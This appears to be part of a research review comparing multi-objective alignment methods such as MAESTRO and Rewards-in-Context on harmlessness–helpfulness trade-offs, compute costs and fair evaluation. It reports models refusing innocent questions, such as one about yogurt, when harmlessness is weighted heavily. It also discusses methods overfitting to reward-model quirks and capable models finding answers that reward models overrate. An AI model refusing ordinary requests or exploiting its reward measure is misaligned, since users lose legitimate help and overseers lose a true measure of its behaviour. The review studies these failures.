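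| Method | Harmless–helpful hypervolume | Humour–helpful hypervolume | Summary hypervolume | Worst weighted reward | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

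MAESTRO leads on both BeaverTails pairs by much more than the variation between runs, but it only ties with Bone Soups on summaries. RiC is last for harmlessness and helpfulness. On summaries, it beats Rewarded Soups, and it beats Panacea by a wide margin even though Panacea optimises the weighted reward directly.

RLHF with a separate run for each of eleven preference vectors took 101.94 GPU hours, and MAESTRO matched or exceeded its results in the researchers' plots. A model trained for one preference vector could always copy what MAESTRO does for that vector, so fully trained RLHF should do at least as well. The RLHF runs must therefore have stopped short of their optimum, which makes them a weaker baseline than they appear.

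With all the weight on helpfulness, MAESTRO answered a question about which animals one can hunt for fun by listing game animals. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

In further tests, leaving out the descriptions of the objectives narrowed the range of trade-offs, but replacing the batch comparison in step 2 with simple rescaling made little difference. A model trained on one pair of objectives also covered most of the front for the other pair when the researchers changed only the prompt. Its range was four to five times as wide as the untrained model's, so it had learned something general about following stated weights.

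Some objectives conflict only weakly, so a short front is not always due to the method. The scores for summary quality and faithfulness had a rank correlation of only −0.19, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same summary for every preference vector, and even separate RLHF runs barely differed.

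### Is MAESTRO really cheaper than Rewards-in-Context?

In its own study, RiC beat RLHF with about a tenth of the GPU time, but in the MAESTRO study it took more than twice as long as the winning method. The times reported in the two studies appear to include different things.

In the MAESTRO study, eleven RLHF runs took 101.94 hours and the two runs for Rewarded Soups took 18.53. Both totals work out to 9.27 hours per run, leaving no time for the ordinary fine-tuning that comes before PPO. In the RiC study by Yang and colleagues, five runs took 1,477.1 hours and two took 622.7. The difference implies about 285 hours per run plus 53 hours of shared fine-tuning. RiC's own first stage, which had the same number of steps, took 54.0 hours. The RiC totals therefore seem to include the fine-tuning before PPO, while the MAESTRO totals seem to omit it.

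This favours MAESTRO, because RiC's 20.12 hours include all training from the base model onwards. In the 2024 study, RiC's first stage took 35% of its total time with two online rounds and 52% with one. If the same shares apply here, the missing stage would take 7 to 10.5 hours and bring MAESTRO's total to between 16 and 19.5 hours, a small saving over RiC.

Dataset size matters even more. RiC trains for 20,000 steps on any dataset. At the original eight examples per step, that is one pass through HH-RLHF's 160,000 examples but more than five through BeaverTails' 30,000. The PPO methods make one pass through either dataset. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's PPO stage would take roughly five times as long as on BeaverTails, or about 48 hours, while RiC's first stage would take no longer. RiC would probably need less compute than MAESTRO there, and with a shorter schedule it would have needed less on BeaverTails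 too.

### Why did Rewards-in-Context score lower?

One plausible reason for the gap is that competitors chose RiC's settings. The MAESTRO researchers tried several learning rates for Panacea and MO-ODPO, which they had to program themselves, but ran RiC with its original settings from HH-RLHF. Five passes through the smaller BeaverTails dataset could have led RiC to memorise responses instead of learning what the scores mean. In the MOC study, which used HH-RLHF, RiC stayed slightly ahead of Rewarded Soups on both pairs. But MAESTRO also beat RiC on HH-RLHF, so poor settings for BeaverTails can't explain the whole gap.

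The number of online rounds is a weaker explanation. RiC's results improved with each of the two rounds in its own tests, and nobody has reported where the improvement stops. But each round generates 20,000 responses, and one pass of MAESTRO through BeaverTails generates about 30,000 for PPO, so the totals are similar. The methods differ more in how they use the responses. MAESTRO updates the model after every batch of 64, so later responses come from a better model, while RiC collects a whole round before it trains. PPO also makes poor responses less likely as well as good ones more likely, while RiC learns only by imitating responses.

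RiC's conversion rule may also contribute. It turns a weight of zero into a request for the lowest score, so a user who puts all the weight on harmlessness loses helpfulness that they could have kept without losing any harmlessness. This shrinks the front at its ends and could help explain the very low worst-case reward. Yang and colleagues found little difference between two versions of the rule, but both treat a weight of zero this way. Researchers could test this explanation without retraining by giving an existing RiC model different target rewards.

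#### Scores from other reward models

The strongest evidence against RiC came when the MAESTRO researchers rescored all the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still scored highest on both datasets, while RiC fell well below every method based on reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that RiC had learned the quirks of its particular reward models instead of the objectives those models were meant to measure.

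Tuan and colleagues provide independent support for this. When they switched to other reward models, the correlation between requested and achieved safety fell by more than half for a model trained by imitation. RiC's labels also give scores to one decimal place, so the language model learns small quirks of the reward model.

But this explanation is incomplete, because the other methods used the same reward models and optimised much harder for high scores. Bai and colleagues saw this kind of optimisation cause overfitting in RLHF, so if overfitting fully explained the result, we would expect PPO to suffer too. RiC also ranked last for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails under the original reward models, so its poor results under the new ones may partly reflect the same weakness. The test used only one new reward model per objective and no human ratings, so it can't distinguish between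 these explanations.

A further problem with the HH-RLHF half of the test is that the models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores and the new one gave them low scores, whichever method had produced them. The researchers therefore trust the BeaverTails result more, since refusing is usually the right response to its harmful questions. The yogurt refusals also illustrate a risk with MAESTRO, which can follow a user's weights and still optimise a poor measure of harmlessness.

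### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

RiC differs from MAESTRO in both what the prompt contains and how the model learns. Earlier work covers the other combinations, at least roughly.

| Number or label in the prompt | Learned by imitation | Learned by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Target reward | RiC, SteerLM | PPO version of Tuan and colleagues |
| Preference | UC-MOA | MOC, MAESTRO, MO-ODPO |

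Tuan and colleagues kept the target reward and changed only the training method, from fine-tuning to PPO. This gave much better control of safety but not of helpfulness, which suggests that optimisation accounts for part of the advantage regardless of the prompt. No study has yet trained models with all four combinations of prompt and training method under the same conditions.

Such a study would start every method from the same model and give each the same prompts, the same number of newly generated and scored responses, and the same amount of tuning. It would include every stage of training when comparing the resources used. It would test all methods on the same preference vectors, with one reference point, and grade the answers with human raters and several held-out reward models. It should separately check whether the model meets exact targets, since a method that maximises a weighted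 sum isn't designed to do that.

### Do the results apply to frontier models?

MOC and MAESTRO have been tested only on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly Llama 2, released in 2023. The researchers trained small LoRA adapters instead of the whole model and limited assistant answers to 128 tokens. Their reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness were versions of GPT-2.

Today's frontier models are far more capable than Llama 2, which could change the comparison in either direction. Stating the weights in the prompt hardly affected the untrained model, so training had a lot to add. A model that already follows such instructions well might gain much less from training. But a stronger starting model also produces a wider range of responses, which would give methods like MO-ODPO more informative pairs to learn from and improve the data that RiC generates for itself.

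A more capable model may also be better at finding answers that a reward model overrates, which would most affect methods that maximise reward. It is also unclear how well these methods work with more objectives. The language experiments stopped at three, where MOC's control had already weakened. In a simple fruit-collecting game with six objectives, MOC reached a hypervolume of 15,606, against 5,742 for PPO on a weighted sum. None of these studies tested agents that use tools over many turns, where an early choice about safety can limit how helpful every later step can be.
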